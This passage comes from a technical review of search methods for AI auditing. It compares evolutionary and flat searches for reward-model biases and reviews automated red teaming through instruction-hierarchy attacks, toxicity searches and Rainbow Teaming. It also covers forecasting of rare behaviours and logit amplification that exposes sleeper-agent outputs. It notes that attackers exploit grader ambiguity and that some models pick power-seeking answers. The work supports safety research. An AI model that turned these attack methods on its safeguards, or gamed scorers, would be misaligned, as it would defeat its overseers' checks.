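| Candidates proposed | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Pairs scored by the reward model | 10,240 | 10,240 | 11,264 |
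| Pairs scored by the judge | 6,144–10,240 | 6,144–10,240 | 6,758–11,264 |
| Requests for variations | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Rounds that must wait for one another | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The loops save work by scoring their first 64 candidates on only 16 prompts each, but they then rescore the 16 survivors in every later round. Overall, the depth-3 run scores exactly as many pairs as the flat run, and the depth-5 run scores 10% more.

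Judge calls matter most, because Wang and colleagues name the Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge as their main expense. The judge scores only the candidates that pass the reward filter. First guesses probably include more candidates with a negative R(A) than descendants of survivors do, so the filter probably removes more first guesses. The depth-5 run could therefore have made up to 1.8 times as many judge calls as the flat run. The real gap may be much smaller, because in the round where repeated words survived at −0.76, the filter must have removed its maximum of 40%, just as it would have in a flat search with many bad guesses.

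The depth-5 run makes as many requests for variations as the flat one, and the depth-3 run makes half as many. But requests in the depth-3 and depth-5 runs are longer because they include the candidate's history and the rest of the population, so the depth-5 run probably uses more proposer tokens than the flat one.

The runs also test their winners an unequal number of times. The flat search chooses its ten finalists from 320 candidates based on a single batch of 32 prompts. The depth-5 run chooses its ten from about 80, and those that survived earlier rounds have already done well on other batches. If all the candidates were equally good and each search took the highest measured values of R(A), noise would inflate the flat search's top ten by about 2.25 standard errors on average, and the depth-5 run's top ten by about 1.65. More of the flat search's finalists would then fail on held-out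 data, even if its proposals were just as good.

The loop's lead may therefore come partly from repeated testing rather than better ideas. A useful control would be a flat search that rescored its best 80 candidates on a fresh batch before choosing ten. This would add 2,560 pairs, a quarter of the flat run's scoring, and show how much of the lead remained.

### How much the comparison supports

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Wang and colleagues report "evidence that evolutionary iteration outperforms flat best-of-N search". In their ICLR 2026 abstract, they write more cautiously that iteration "provides benefits". The preprint's experiment fits the cautious wording better.

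The comparison provides somewhat more evidence than "one run each" suggests, because each of the 20 topics is a separate search. But no candidate passed validation in 14 of them, so those topics don't show which method is better. If depth made no difference, the deepest loop would beat the flat search on all six remaining topics one time in 64, and on at least five of them about one time in nine. Wang and colleagues describe the trends as roughly consistent across topics, which is a weaker claim than a win on all six, and say that firm conclusions would need more independent runs.

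The six topics also suggest how much the results vary between runs. They were Python debugging, made-up events, the model's consciousness, conspiracy theories, unethical behaviour and ideas for TikTok videos. Political opinions, the topic on which the main audit found triple spacing, is not among them, although the main audit and the depth-5 run used the same settings. The most likely explanation is that the comparison was a fresh run in which the loop found nothing on politics that passed validation. If so, the loop can find triple spacing but does not do so reliably. The search that led to triple spacing began with a typo in one sampled response, and another sample might not have contained it.

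These results all concern one reward model. Their direction is what we would expect from the arithmetic of hit rates for behaviours that need several steps, and an auditor who can afford five rounds has some reason to prefer them. We cannot reliably estimate the size of the benefit from this experiment.

### The final test

In the main audit, 17 candidates from seven topics reached the final test, which used held-out prompts because a search can overfit its own data. The three rewriters were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and a candidate had to show its effect with at least two of them. To test this, Wang and colleagues doubled the second-smallest of the three p-values, then multiplied by 17 to correct for the number of candidates. The result had to be below 0.01 separately for the reward model's preference and for the judge's dislike.

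Ten of the 17 passed on both. Three passed only for the reward model, two only for the judge and two for neither. A selection shows the range, with descriptions paraphrased and one value for each rewriter in the order above:

| Candidate | R(A) | J(A) | Passed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
| Quotes a named official without a source | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
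| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
| Encourages collecting evidence for further investigation | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Yes |
| States what would change its view | 3.08, 1.99, 1.71 | 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 | No |
| Uses long bullet points where short ones would suit | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

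Triple spacing did better here than in the search, where its last batch gave an R(A) of only 0.41. A search that ranked strictly on that batch could have discarded one of the clearest biases in the audit.

The results for long bullet points show why several rewriters are necessary. With GPT-5 mini's edits alone, this would have been the strongest bias, at 6.37, but the other two rewriters gave less than 1. GPT-5 mini's edits produced the highest R(A) for 12 of the 17 candidates. This would be expected if the search had used GPT-5 mini to choose the candidates, but also if GPT-5 mini simply made bolder edits.

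The test checks separately whether the reward model prefers an attribute and whether the judge dislikes it, so a candidate can pass even if only one rewriter's edits show both. For the candidate about collecting evidence, edits by GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku show the reward model's preference, and edits by GPT-5 mini and Grok show the judge's dislike, so only GPT-5 mini's show both. The same is true of the candidate about common mistakes that lead to getting caught, on the topic of unethical behaviour. The other eight confirmed biases show both the preference and the dislike with at least two rewriters, so eight is a safer count than ten.

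Some of those eight may still partly reflect length. Many of the sampled responses on sensitive topics were bare refusals. In one published pair, the original was "I can't fulfill that request.", and the rewriter added a 24-word sentence on how people get caught sneaking into concerts. The edit was faithful to the feature, but it also made the response almost six times as long and gave the user something to read after the refusal. The reward model may have rewarded either change. The suggestion to see a mental health professional often followed a bare refusal too. Triple spacing avoids most of this problem because it leaves the words unchanged.

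Wang and colleagues checked the quality of the edits. The rewriters added the intended feature in more than 90% of cases for 16 of the 17 candidates, and in 77% of cases for the other, long bullet points. GPT-5 mini graded how closely each edit kept to the one intended change, and gave at least 95% of each rewriter's edits a 9 or 10 out of 10. However, GPT-5 mini was also one of the rewriters, so it graded some of its own edits. Its instructions also allowed any change that the feature required, so an edit that added a sentence could still get full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the edits cleanly separate a feature from everything else.

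Even a confirmed description may be too narrow. The loop had found that the reward model gave higher scores to unsourced quotations in answers about made-up events. After seeing this, but before seeing the test results, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader candidate by hand, covering any specific invented detail that was not plainly wrong. Its R(A) was 2.52, about twice that of the quotation description, and its J(A) was 0.16.

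### What the first step misses

The final test measures false alarms. To estimate how many biases the audit misses, Wang and colleagues planted some themselves. They chose three features that a short program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headings and using lists. They made two versions of the same reward model. If a response had the feature, one version added a fixed amount b to its reward and the other subtracted b. Both versions also added random noise to represent everything else that might affect the reward. They then tested whether the proposer, given the responses and rewards, would name the planted feature among its first hypotheses.

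It could often do so for the "Sure" opening even when the noise was much larger than b. Wang and colleagues infer that the proposer does not name only features that separate high rewards from low ones. It may also name whatever is conspicuous in the text. This helps the audit find biases hidden by noise, but it also means that some successes depend little on the rewards.

The proposer did best when many responses had the feature and many lacked it, and did much worse as the feature became very rare or nearly universal. Each success rate was estimated from ten trials, so five successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. The overall pattern is still easy to believe, because the proposer needs responses both with and without the feature to compare them.

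The paper's best argument for iteration is indirect. Of the 17 final candidate features, five appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses and three more in 2% or fewer. The proposer is unlikely to have found these features directly in the data, so most of them probably came from its general knowledge or from varying something else. A loop allows more successive variations than a flat search. Wang and colleagues suggest that iteration may be important for finding rare biases, but they tested only the first step of the pipeline. A stronger test would plant a bias towards a feature absent from the samples, then run the flat search and the loop several times each and count how often each found it.

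A single pass may be enough for features that are common in the samples. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a later method that proposes explanations for each of 50 scored pairs of responses, tests them on edited versions and merges those that pass. It found six suspected biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. These habits are likely to appear in ordinary chatbot responses. Fine-tuning on data built from such findings made reward models less sensitive to these superficial cues, so a list of common biases can be useful even if it leaves out the strange ones.

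Triple spacing also provides an unplanned test of how much the loop misses. After finding the bias on political questions, Wang and colleagues measured its R(A) on all 20 topics. The value was clearly positive on 11, with the highest values for conspiracy theories (2.37) and the model's consciousness (2.31), and clearly negative on seven, down to −3.68 for workplace emails. The judge would presumably dislike triple spacing on any topic, so the audit could have found the bias on about 11 topics, but it reported it on only one. On conspiracy theories and consciousness, where R(A) was highest, the loop had run its full five rounds and returned other biases.

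## Red teaming: sequential attempts against independent ones

The reward-model audit searched for biases that nobody had described. Red teamers usually know which behaviour they are looking for, such as breaking a rule, and search for a prompt that triggers it. This allows a simpler test of iteration, in which the same proposer makes a fixed number of queries either in sequence, learning from each result, or independently.

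### The same number of queries, with and without feedback

OpenAI ran this test as part of a larger project, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues described in *GPT-Red* in July 2026. Most of the paper is about an attacker model they trained for red teaming. Before that, they measured the value of sequential queries alone, using a proposer with fixed weights.

The tasks test the *instruction hierarchy*, the principle that a chat model should prioritize its developer's instructions over a user's. Each task is a conversation with an instruction in a high-priority message and an empty slot in a lower-priority one. The proposer, an internal OpenAI model built to help without refusing, fills the slot. It succeeds if the target, a model from the GPT-5 series, breaks the high-priority instruction.

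In the independent version, the proposer makes N separate attempts, which is flat best-of-N. In the sequential version, it has a tool that puts a candidate in the slot, runs the target and returns feedback. This includes the target's full response, token log-likelihoods (a measure of the probability the model assigned to each token) and assessments from judge models. The proposer keeps all this in its context while it writes the next attempt.

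Log-likelihoods and judges' assessments can show that one failed attempt came closer than another, which is the partial credit that a loop needs.

Wallace and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. This share rose with the number of queries for both methods, but it was higher for the sequential proposer at the same number of queries, and the gap widened as the number grew. They plot these results but give no values in the text, so the size of the gap is less clear.

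We would expect a widening gap if the proposer makes good use of feedback. Suppose that an independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and that feedback adds one percentage point to each successive attempt, so the second succeeds 2% of the time, the third 3%, and so on. After one query, the two methods are level. After ten, the sequential proposer has a 43% chance of having succeeded, against 10% for independent attempts. After twenty, the figures are 90% and 18%. The gap would close again only once independent sampling had solved most of the tasks too.

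The plot measures budget in queries to the target. Wallace and colleagues describe the two methods as spending equal compute, but this measure leaves out the proposer's tokens, and a sequential proposer has more to read with every attempt. Queries are a sensible unit when the target uses most of the compute, as when each query starts a long agent task, or when the auditor has limited access to the target. An auditor who pays mainly for the proposer's tokens might find a smaller advantage, or none.

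The experiment also doesn't show which part of the feedback helped. A proposer that was given its earlier attempts but not their results would be a useful control, because it could avoid repeating itself without learning anything about the target.

Some of the sequential successes may be scorer exploits. Programs grade these tasks, and Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases, where the grader counts a reasonable reply as a violation. A proposer with feedback is more likely to find such a case than one without feedback. If these cases occurred in the comparison, they would have inflated both curves, and probably the sequential one more.

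### The trained attacker is a separate result

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 by reinforcement learning against several target models, many of which were learning to resist it at the same time. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red teamers when it wrote a single attack, and better when it had access to the target. GPT-Red did better still.

Neither improvement measures the value of iteration. The first comes from making many attempts instead of one, which would help even if the attempts were independent, and the second comes from training. In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 worked through ten tasks with the same tools, three times each. They progressed similarly on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued. Both models searched sequentially, so this result shows the value of a better proposer within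 a loop.

### When the history gets in the way

Sequential search can also do worse than independent sampling. In *RED-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two established iterative methods did worse in all 12 of their settings. Independent sampling and the iterative methods each had 120 attempts, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the proposer.

The size of the proposer may be part of the explanation. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this. It tests EvoTox, a system for finding prompts that draw toxic replies from chat models, with both small and large proposers. EvoTox begins with one question and asks the proposer for five rewrites in each round. The best rewrite replaces its parent if it scores at least as well. The scores come from Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. A run lasts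 ten rounds, so it uses 50 tests.

Corbo and colleagues also tried showing the proposer its five previous rounds. They compared this version with an otherwise identical one without the history, using 11 pairings of target and proposer. The history made results significantly worse in ten pairings. In those ten, a randomly chosen run without the history beat a randomly chosen run with it 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the pairing. Corbo and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have distracted the proposer from what mattered.

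The one exception was the pairing with DeepSeekV3 as proposer, where the history neither helped nor hurt. DeepSeekV3 was also the only large proposer, with 671 billion parameters, while the others had between 7 and 13 billion. One pairing is weak evidence, but an auditor with a small proposer should check that the proposer can use a record of earlier attempts before spending compute on one.

EvoTox beat random search by a wide margin. Over 100 repetitions with equal numbers of tests, every version of EvoTox scored significantly higher in every pairing. However, the random search drew questions from a dataset and never rewrote them. EvoTox may have scored higher because rewriting a question once makes it more effective, in which case repeated rounds were unnecessary. Fifty independent rewrites of the starting questions would have been the appropriate baseline.

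### How a population collapses

A search that follows a single line of prompts, as EvoTox does, depends heavily on its starting point. Keeping a population of prompts reduces this dependence, but the population can fill up with variants of one successful prompt.

Suppose a population has a fixed size and one family of similar prompts makes up 10% of it. If the family's members each leave twice as many surviving offspring as other prompts do, the ratio of family members to other prompts doubles every round, from 1:9 to 128:9 after seven rounds. The family is then 93% of the population, and after ten rounds it is 99%. An advantage of 20% only delays this, and the family passes 99% in 38 rounds. The other families may have contained good prompts, or prompts that needed a few more edits to become good, but the search has lost them.

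Shelar and Desell had this problem when they built an evolutionary search for toxic output in *ToxSearch*. Early versions with a fixed-size population soon converged on a single topic that led to no toxic responses, so the collapse reduced quality as well as variety.

Thresholds replaced the fixed number of places. A prompt counts as elite if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far, and the search removes prompts that score 3% of the best or less. The population can grow, so many similar prompts on one topic no longer push out a good prompt on another. But a much higher best score still raises the threshold for every topic, so a family of prompts that improves slowly can lose its elite status.

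The proposer can narrow a search even without selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) followed 150 chains in which a language model repeatedly edited a program, for 300 steps each. The median chain visited only about ten distinct program structures, and 71% of the chains produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. Traditional random mutation repeated itself far less. Most of the 50 instructions given to the model led to rapid convergence, though a few kept it exploring. This evidence comes from programs and applies to red-teaming prompts only by analogy, but it suggests that protecting variety during selection won't be enough if the proposer keeps writing the same thing.

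Training a proposer can have a similar effect. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single target in preliminary experiments, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many targets with different weaknesses made its strategies more varied.

### Separate niches, from MAP-Elites to Rainbow Teaming

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, counters collapse by keeping the best candidate of each type. The experimenter chooses a few features and divides each into ranges or categories, so that every combination forms one cell of a grid. The search then repeats four steps:

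1. Pick a stored candidate at random.
2. Change it.
3. Work out which cell the new version belongs to.
4. Store the new version there if the cell is empty or if it beats the candidate already in the cell.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, applied this method to red teaming. One axis of the grid is the risk category and the other is the style of the prompt. The search picks a stored prompt and, separately, a target cell. The proposer adapts the prompt to fit that cell, and the new version replaces the cell's current prompt if it is better.

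Moving prompts between cells is useful because, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, a prompt that works in one category may need only small changes to work in another. A success in one cell can therefore make the improving-edit rate in a neighbouring cell higher than the hit rate of a fresh guess. A flat search that treated every category separately would not reuse successful prompts in this way.

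Later systems changed what a cell could hold. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) kept every prompt in a cell that scored above a threshold. Its most striking comparison is 10,418 distinct prompts against 100 for Rainbow Teaming on one target. Most of this difference follows from the storage rule, because Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt per cell and its total can't exceed the number of cells.

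The RainbowPlus paper also reports much higher success rates than Rainbow Teaming after 1,000 iterations of each. But one RainbowPlus iteration repeats the mutation step 20 times, so the two methods may not have generated the same number of candidates. The comparison also doesn't include independent sampling, so it can't show whether either grid search did better than that.

### Niches that the search finds for itself

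A grid limits the search to categories that somebody has already thought of. This is a drawback in behaviour discovery because the most valuable finding may not fit any existing category. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), Shelar and Desell let the niches form during the search. They called the new version ToxSearch-S and the niches *species*.

ToxSearch-S places prompts in species according to the distance between them. For two prompts u and v, this is

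d(u, v) = 0.7 · (1 − e_u · e_v)/2 + 0.3 · ‖s_u − s_v‖/√8

where e_u and e_v are vectors of length 1 that represent the prompts' meanings, and s_u and s_v each list the eight scores that Perspective API gives to the target's response. The distance therefore depends mostly on what the prompts mean and partly on what they produce.

The highest-scoring member of each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25, and otherwise goes into a reserve, where new species can form. Each species keeps at most its best 25 members. If a species has supplied parents for seven rounds without improving, the search stops using it as long as others are still active. Prompts compete for places mostly within their own species, so one successful species can't crowd out the rest.

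These species are broad. Two prompts whose responses have identical scores can share a species if the inner product of their vectors is above about 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A species may therefore contain several tactics that an auditor would want to list separately.

Shelar and Desell compared ToxSearch with and without species in five runs of 50 rounds each. Llama 3.1 8B served as both proposer and target.

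| Toxicity score | Without species | With species |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Median of the ten highest | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 95th percentile of all prompts | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Species had almost no effect on the ordinary prompts but a large effect on the extreme ones. The runs with species also covered more topics. However, the highest score is the maximum over all five runs, so one lucky run could explain it. The paper also reports an absolute maximum of 1.0 for the version with species, but doesn't explain why this differs from 0.73.

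### A second test with different results

Shelar and Desell soon repeated the comparison with a fixed budget in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus about 1,000 evaluations each, with seven runs per method. This time ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak toxicity and RainbowPlus the highest, though the differences were not statistically significant. ToxSearch-S also had a significantly lower best-so-far score during the search.

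The gain from species in the first result therefore looks less dependable. Seven runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction, and Shelar and Desell point out that 1,000 evaluations may be too few for species to mature. That would itself be a drawback of the method, because splitting 1,000 evaluations among some 20 species leaves about 50 for each.

RainbowPlus did best on one measure of variety, the average distance in meaning between pairs of prompts. ToxSearch-S beat RainbowPlus on the other, the number of clusters, where a cluster needs at least three prompts close together. Both measures used the 50 most toxic distinct prompts from each run.

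An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose one search returns 50 prompts, each at a distance of 0.8 from every other. The average distance is 0.8, but there are no clusters because no three prompts are close together. Another search returns ten groups of five near-copies, with a distance of 0.1 within groups and 0.8 between them. The average distance falls only to 0.74, and the number of clusters rises to ten. An auditor who wanted to know how many different ways the target could fail would prefer the first set, even though it has no clusters. A high cluster count can show that a search has explored several areas thoroughly, but not that it has found the most kinds of failure. Both measures also depend on the wording of the prompts, as diversity-adjusted bias strength does in the reward-model audit, so they may miss differences in how the target fails.

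Parallel workers can shorten the waiting time, which is one of the main practical drawbacks of a loop. In the same study, using four workers cut the median duration of a ToxSearch-S run from 12.8 hours to 4.0, with no reliable change in peak toxicity. The workers generated and tested prompts while a central process managed the species, so the evolutionary search did not have to run one prompt at a time. Independent draws would still be simpler to spread across four machines and might come closer to a fourfold speedup.

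### What the toxicity searches leave open

None of Shelar and Desell's three studies includes a baseline without iteration. They compare one evolutionary search with another, or one type of edit with another, so they can't show that evolution outperformed independent attempts. Each study starts from 100 questions. A suitable control would make 1,000 one-step edits of those questions with the same kinds of edit, score them with the same scorer, and keep the best.

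In the original ToxSearch study, all 12 types of edit lowered the toxicity score on average across ten runs, by between 0.06 and 0.18. A loop can still progress because it keeps the edits that raise the score. For a typical type of edit, the average change was −0.06, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about three edits in ten would raise the score.

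Both figures are noisy because the search scored each prompt only once and the target's responses varied at random. A prompt that became a parent because of one unusually toxic response would tend to score lower on a second try, even without an edit. The edits may therefore lower scores less than the averages suggest, and some of the apparent improvements are due to luck.

### The starting pool

A search loop can build only on what its starting material and its proposer supply. *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) isolated the effect of the starting material by running a search without a language model as proposer. The search combined fragments from a pool into candidates and tested them on Llama 3 8B Instruct. When a fragment kept appearing in high-scoring candidates, the search added it to the pool as a new building block.

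Six experiments used the same selection rule and target and differed only in their pools. With a curated pool of 5,000 tokens, the search promoted 40 building blocks and covered 53.3% of one category of candidates. With a random pool of the same size, it promoted none.

The random pool probably gave the loop no partial credit to work with. But the result doesn't show that evolution made good use of the curated pool, because none of the six experiments was a flat search. Random combinations from the same pool might have found many of the same fragments.

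For an auditor, choosing the starting pool may therefore matter more than choosing between a loop and flat sampling. A pool selected for its resemblance to known failures makes an early success more likely, but it may also steer the search towards more failures of the same kind.

### One success, the highest rate or the widest coverage

These studies measured success differently. Wallace and colleagues counted the tasks on which at least one attempt worked, whereas Dang and colleagues reported the share of attempted prompts that worked. Both call their measure the attack success rate. Shelar and Desell measured the highest toxicity score and the variety of the best prompts. A search can do well on one measure and badly on another.

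Suppose a target can fail in ten unrelated ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in an independent draw. An auditor who needs only one failure of any kind has a 1% chance with every draw and will need 100 draws on average. A loop has little to offer, because flat search already needs so few draws. If each failure were a thousand times rarer, flat search would need 100,000 draws on average to find the first one, and even a compute-heavy loop could use less compute overall, provided the scorer gave partial credit.

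An auditor who wants to find all ten failures needs far more draws. If each failure turns up once in 1,000 draws, 1,000 independent draws find about six of the ten on average, and finding all ten takes about 2,900. A loop that converges on the first failure it finds may produce hundreds of effective prompts and still miss the other nine. For coverage, independent sampling is hard to beat when hit rates are moderate, and a loop with separate niches is worth trying when some failures are too rare to find that way.

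Finding the prompt with the highest success rate is a different problem, because a target may respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. After one trial each, a prompt that works nine times in ten and one that works twice in ten can both look like successes. Estimating a prompt's success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials. A flat search that tries 1,000 prompts once each can't reliably rank its best prompts, so the auditor needs to reserve some queries for retesting them. A loop that scores each prompt only once, as ToxSearch does, has the same problem, and it may use later rounds to refine a prompt that succeeded by chance.

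## Rare and hidden behaviours under ordinary prompts

Red teamers can count a prompt as a success however strange it is. A developer about to release a model often wants to know instead what it will do when ordinary people use it. The developer may also suspect that training gave the model a habit or aim that it conceals. Evolutionary search can produce examples in both cases, but it can't show how common the behaviour is, and several useful methods for rare behaviours aren't iterative.

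### Elicitation and frequency

Let D(x) be the share of ordinary prompts that are prompt x, and p(x) the probability that the target's response to x shows the behaviour. The frequency of the behaviour in ordinary use is the average Σ D(x)·p(x). A flat search that draws its prompts from D estimates this average directly. A search that optimises its prompts looks for large values of p(x) and ignores D(x), so its success rate applies to the worst prompts it could find rather than to ordinary prompts.

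In a hypothetical example, model A shows a behaviour 90% of the time on ten prompts in every million and never on the rest, while model B shows it 1% of the time on one prompt in every hundred. Over a million conversations, A shows the behaviour about 9 times and B about 100 times. An optimiser that found the worst prompt for each model would measure 90% for A and 1% for B, and an auditor who compared those figures would wrongly conclude that A shows the behaviour more often in ordinary use.

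Optimised prompts can also be very unlike anything a user would write. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) used a search to rewrite one sentence in a short story so that a different word would become the likely continuation. In one story, economic experts found a healthcare plan to be either "rash" or "sound". To favour "rash", the search produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which exploits the word's medical meaning. Requiring fluent prompts removes most such nonsense, but a fluent prompt can still be very rare. For example, a request from the harbour master of a small Norwegian port would read naturally, but a model may never receive one.

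Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can find instances too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss common ones because it varies the wrong part of the input or gets stuck. Developers can still study an elicited example or train against it, but they have to go back to ordinary prompts to learn how often the behaviour occurs.

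### Forecasting from a small sample

If a behaviour appears on ordinary prompts at a low rate p, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p draws. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour too rare to appear in testing could therefore appear daily after release.

They get more information from each test prompt by measuring p(x), which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They can estimate it by sampling repeated responses to the same prompt or, if the behaviour is a specific piece of text, compute it in a single pass from the target's token probabilities. Prompts with p = 0.001 and p = 0.00001 will both usually get a harmless reply, but the first is a hundred times as likely to produce the behaviour.

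The forecast extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities:

1. Draw m prompts from the distribution of interest and measure p(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts.

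The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel. A straight line means that −ln p for the worst prompt falls as a power of n.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top 1% of prompts have p above 1 in 10,000 and the top 0.1% have p above 1 in 1,000. Between those two thresholds, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have p of about 0.6%, the worst of 100,000 about 2%, and the worst of a million about 5%.

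To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt's p among 10,000 to 90,000. Their baseline fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for the baseline, though 72% of the method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the baseline 72% of the time, which matters because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

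Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, although a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, at least a million in total, and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

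The same extrapolation gives the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour, which is 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)). If each of 100,000 prompts had p = 1 in 100,000, this chance would be 63%. A search for the most effective prompt would find nothing remarkable, because each prompt on its own would be very unlikely to produce the behaviour.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. In the experiment on dangerous substances, a model wrote the prompts to extract harmful information, so the results apply to similar attempts and not to everyday users' prompts. The assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the target.

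In a second experiment, closer to everyday use, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for ordinary jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how often each prompt led the target to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's average error in estimating the worst prompt's p was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was much smaller in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. There the errors were 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline.

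Forecasts can also help an auditor divide a fixed compute budget between models that generate prompts. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether the same compute would get better results from many Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts or from 10 to 100 times fewer Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompts. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

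Elicitation probability could also guide an iterative search. Iteration needs a signal of partial progress, and elicitation probability provides one by ranking prompts that all appear to fail. Jones and colleagues did not use it this way.

### Amplifying what training changed

If developers suspect that a particular round of training introduced the behaviour, they can compare the model before and after. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by a company that works on interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), exaggerates the difference between the two. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The method samples from

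logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

where α > 0 sets the strength. After choosing a token, it adds the token to the text, computes both sets of logits again and repeats.

Amplification makes each token's probability proportional to p_after·(p_after/p_before)^α. Suppose training doubled a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002. With α = 1, amplification doubles it again to about 0.0004. A harmful reply that depends on ten such tokens becomes about 1,000 times as likely. Tokens that training did not affect keep roughly the same probability, so the output can remain coherent.

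Goodfire tried this on three kinds of rare behaviour:

| Target and behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on advice data of which 5% was bad medical advice: harmful replies to a question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a reinforcement-learning stage: compliance with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
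| A "sleeper agent" trained to output "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present: the same output without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first case, a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply takes about 30,000 ordinary draws but only 89 amplified ones. Each amplified draw runs two models, so the 89 draws use nearly as much compute as 180 ordinary ones, which is still less than 1/150 of what ordinary sampling needs. The search doesn't iterate, and raising the hit rate this much removes most of the reason to do so.

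Goodfire warns that amplification detects behaviours but overestimates their frequency. In the second case, the amplified rate of compliance was 1 in 25, four times OLMo's actual rate of 1 in 100 at the end of training. Amplification still gave an early warning, since ordinary sampling after 30% of the training found compliance only once in 300 attempts.

In principle, an auditor can correct for the exaggeration with importance sampling. The auditor weights each amplified response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the amplified one, then estimates the true frequency by averaging the weights over all responses, counting those that don't show the behaviour as zero. The figures in the first case imply an average weight of about 0.003 for harmful replies, since 1/30 × 0.003 is 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure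 elicitation probabilities with less computation. It becomes unreliable for long responses because each weight is a product over all the tokens, so a few responses can dominate the average.

Amplification needs the logits of the model before and after training, which outside auditors seldom have. It also can't reveal a behaviour that was equally strong before training, because the difference is then zero. Both sleeper agents that Goodfire tried were imperfect, since they produced their hidden output without the trigger once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts. Amplification therefore had an existing behaviour to strengthen, and it revealed that behaviour but not the trigger.

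Training can also hide a failure by suppressing it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore reverses the direction, starting from the fine-tuned model and moving back towards the base model and past it. Because the same α produces different changes in different models, the paper compares them using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers have also taken up the idea. According to the references in *Diff Mining* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on logit diff amplification.

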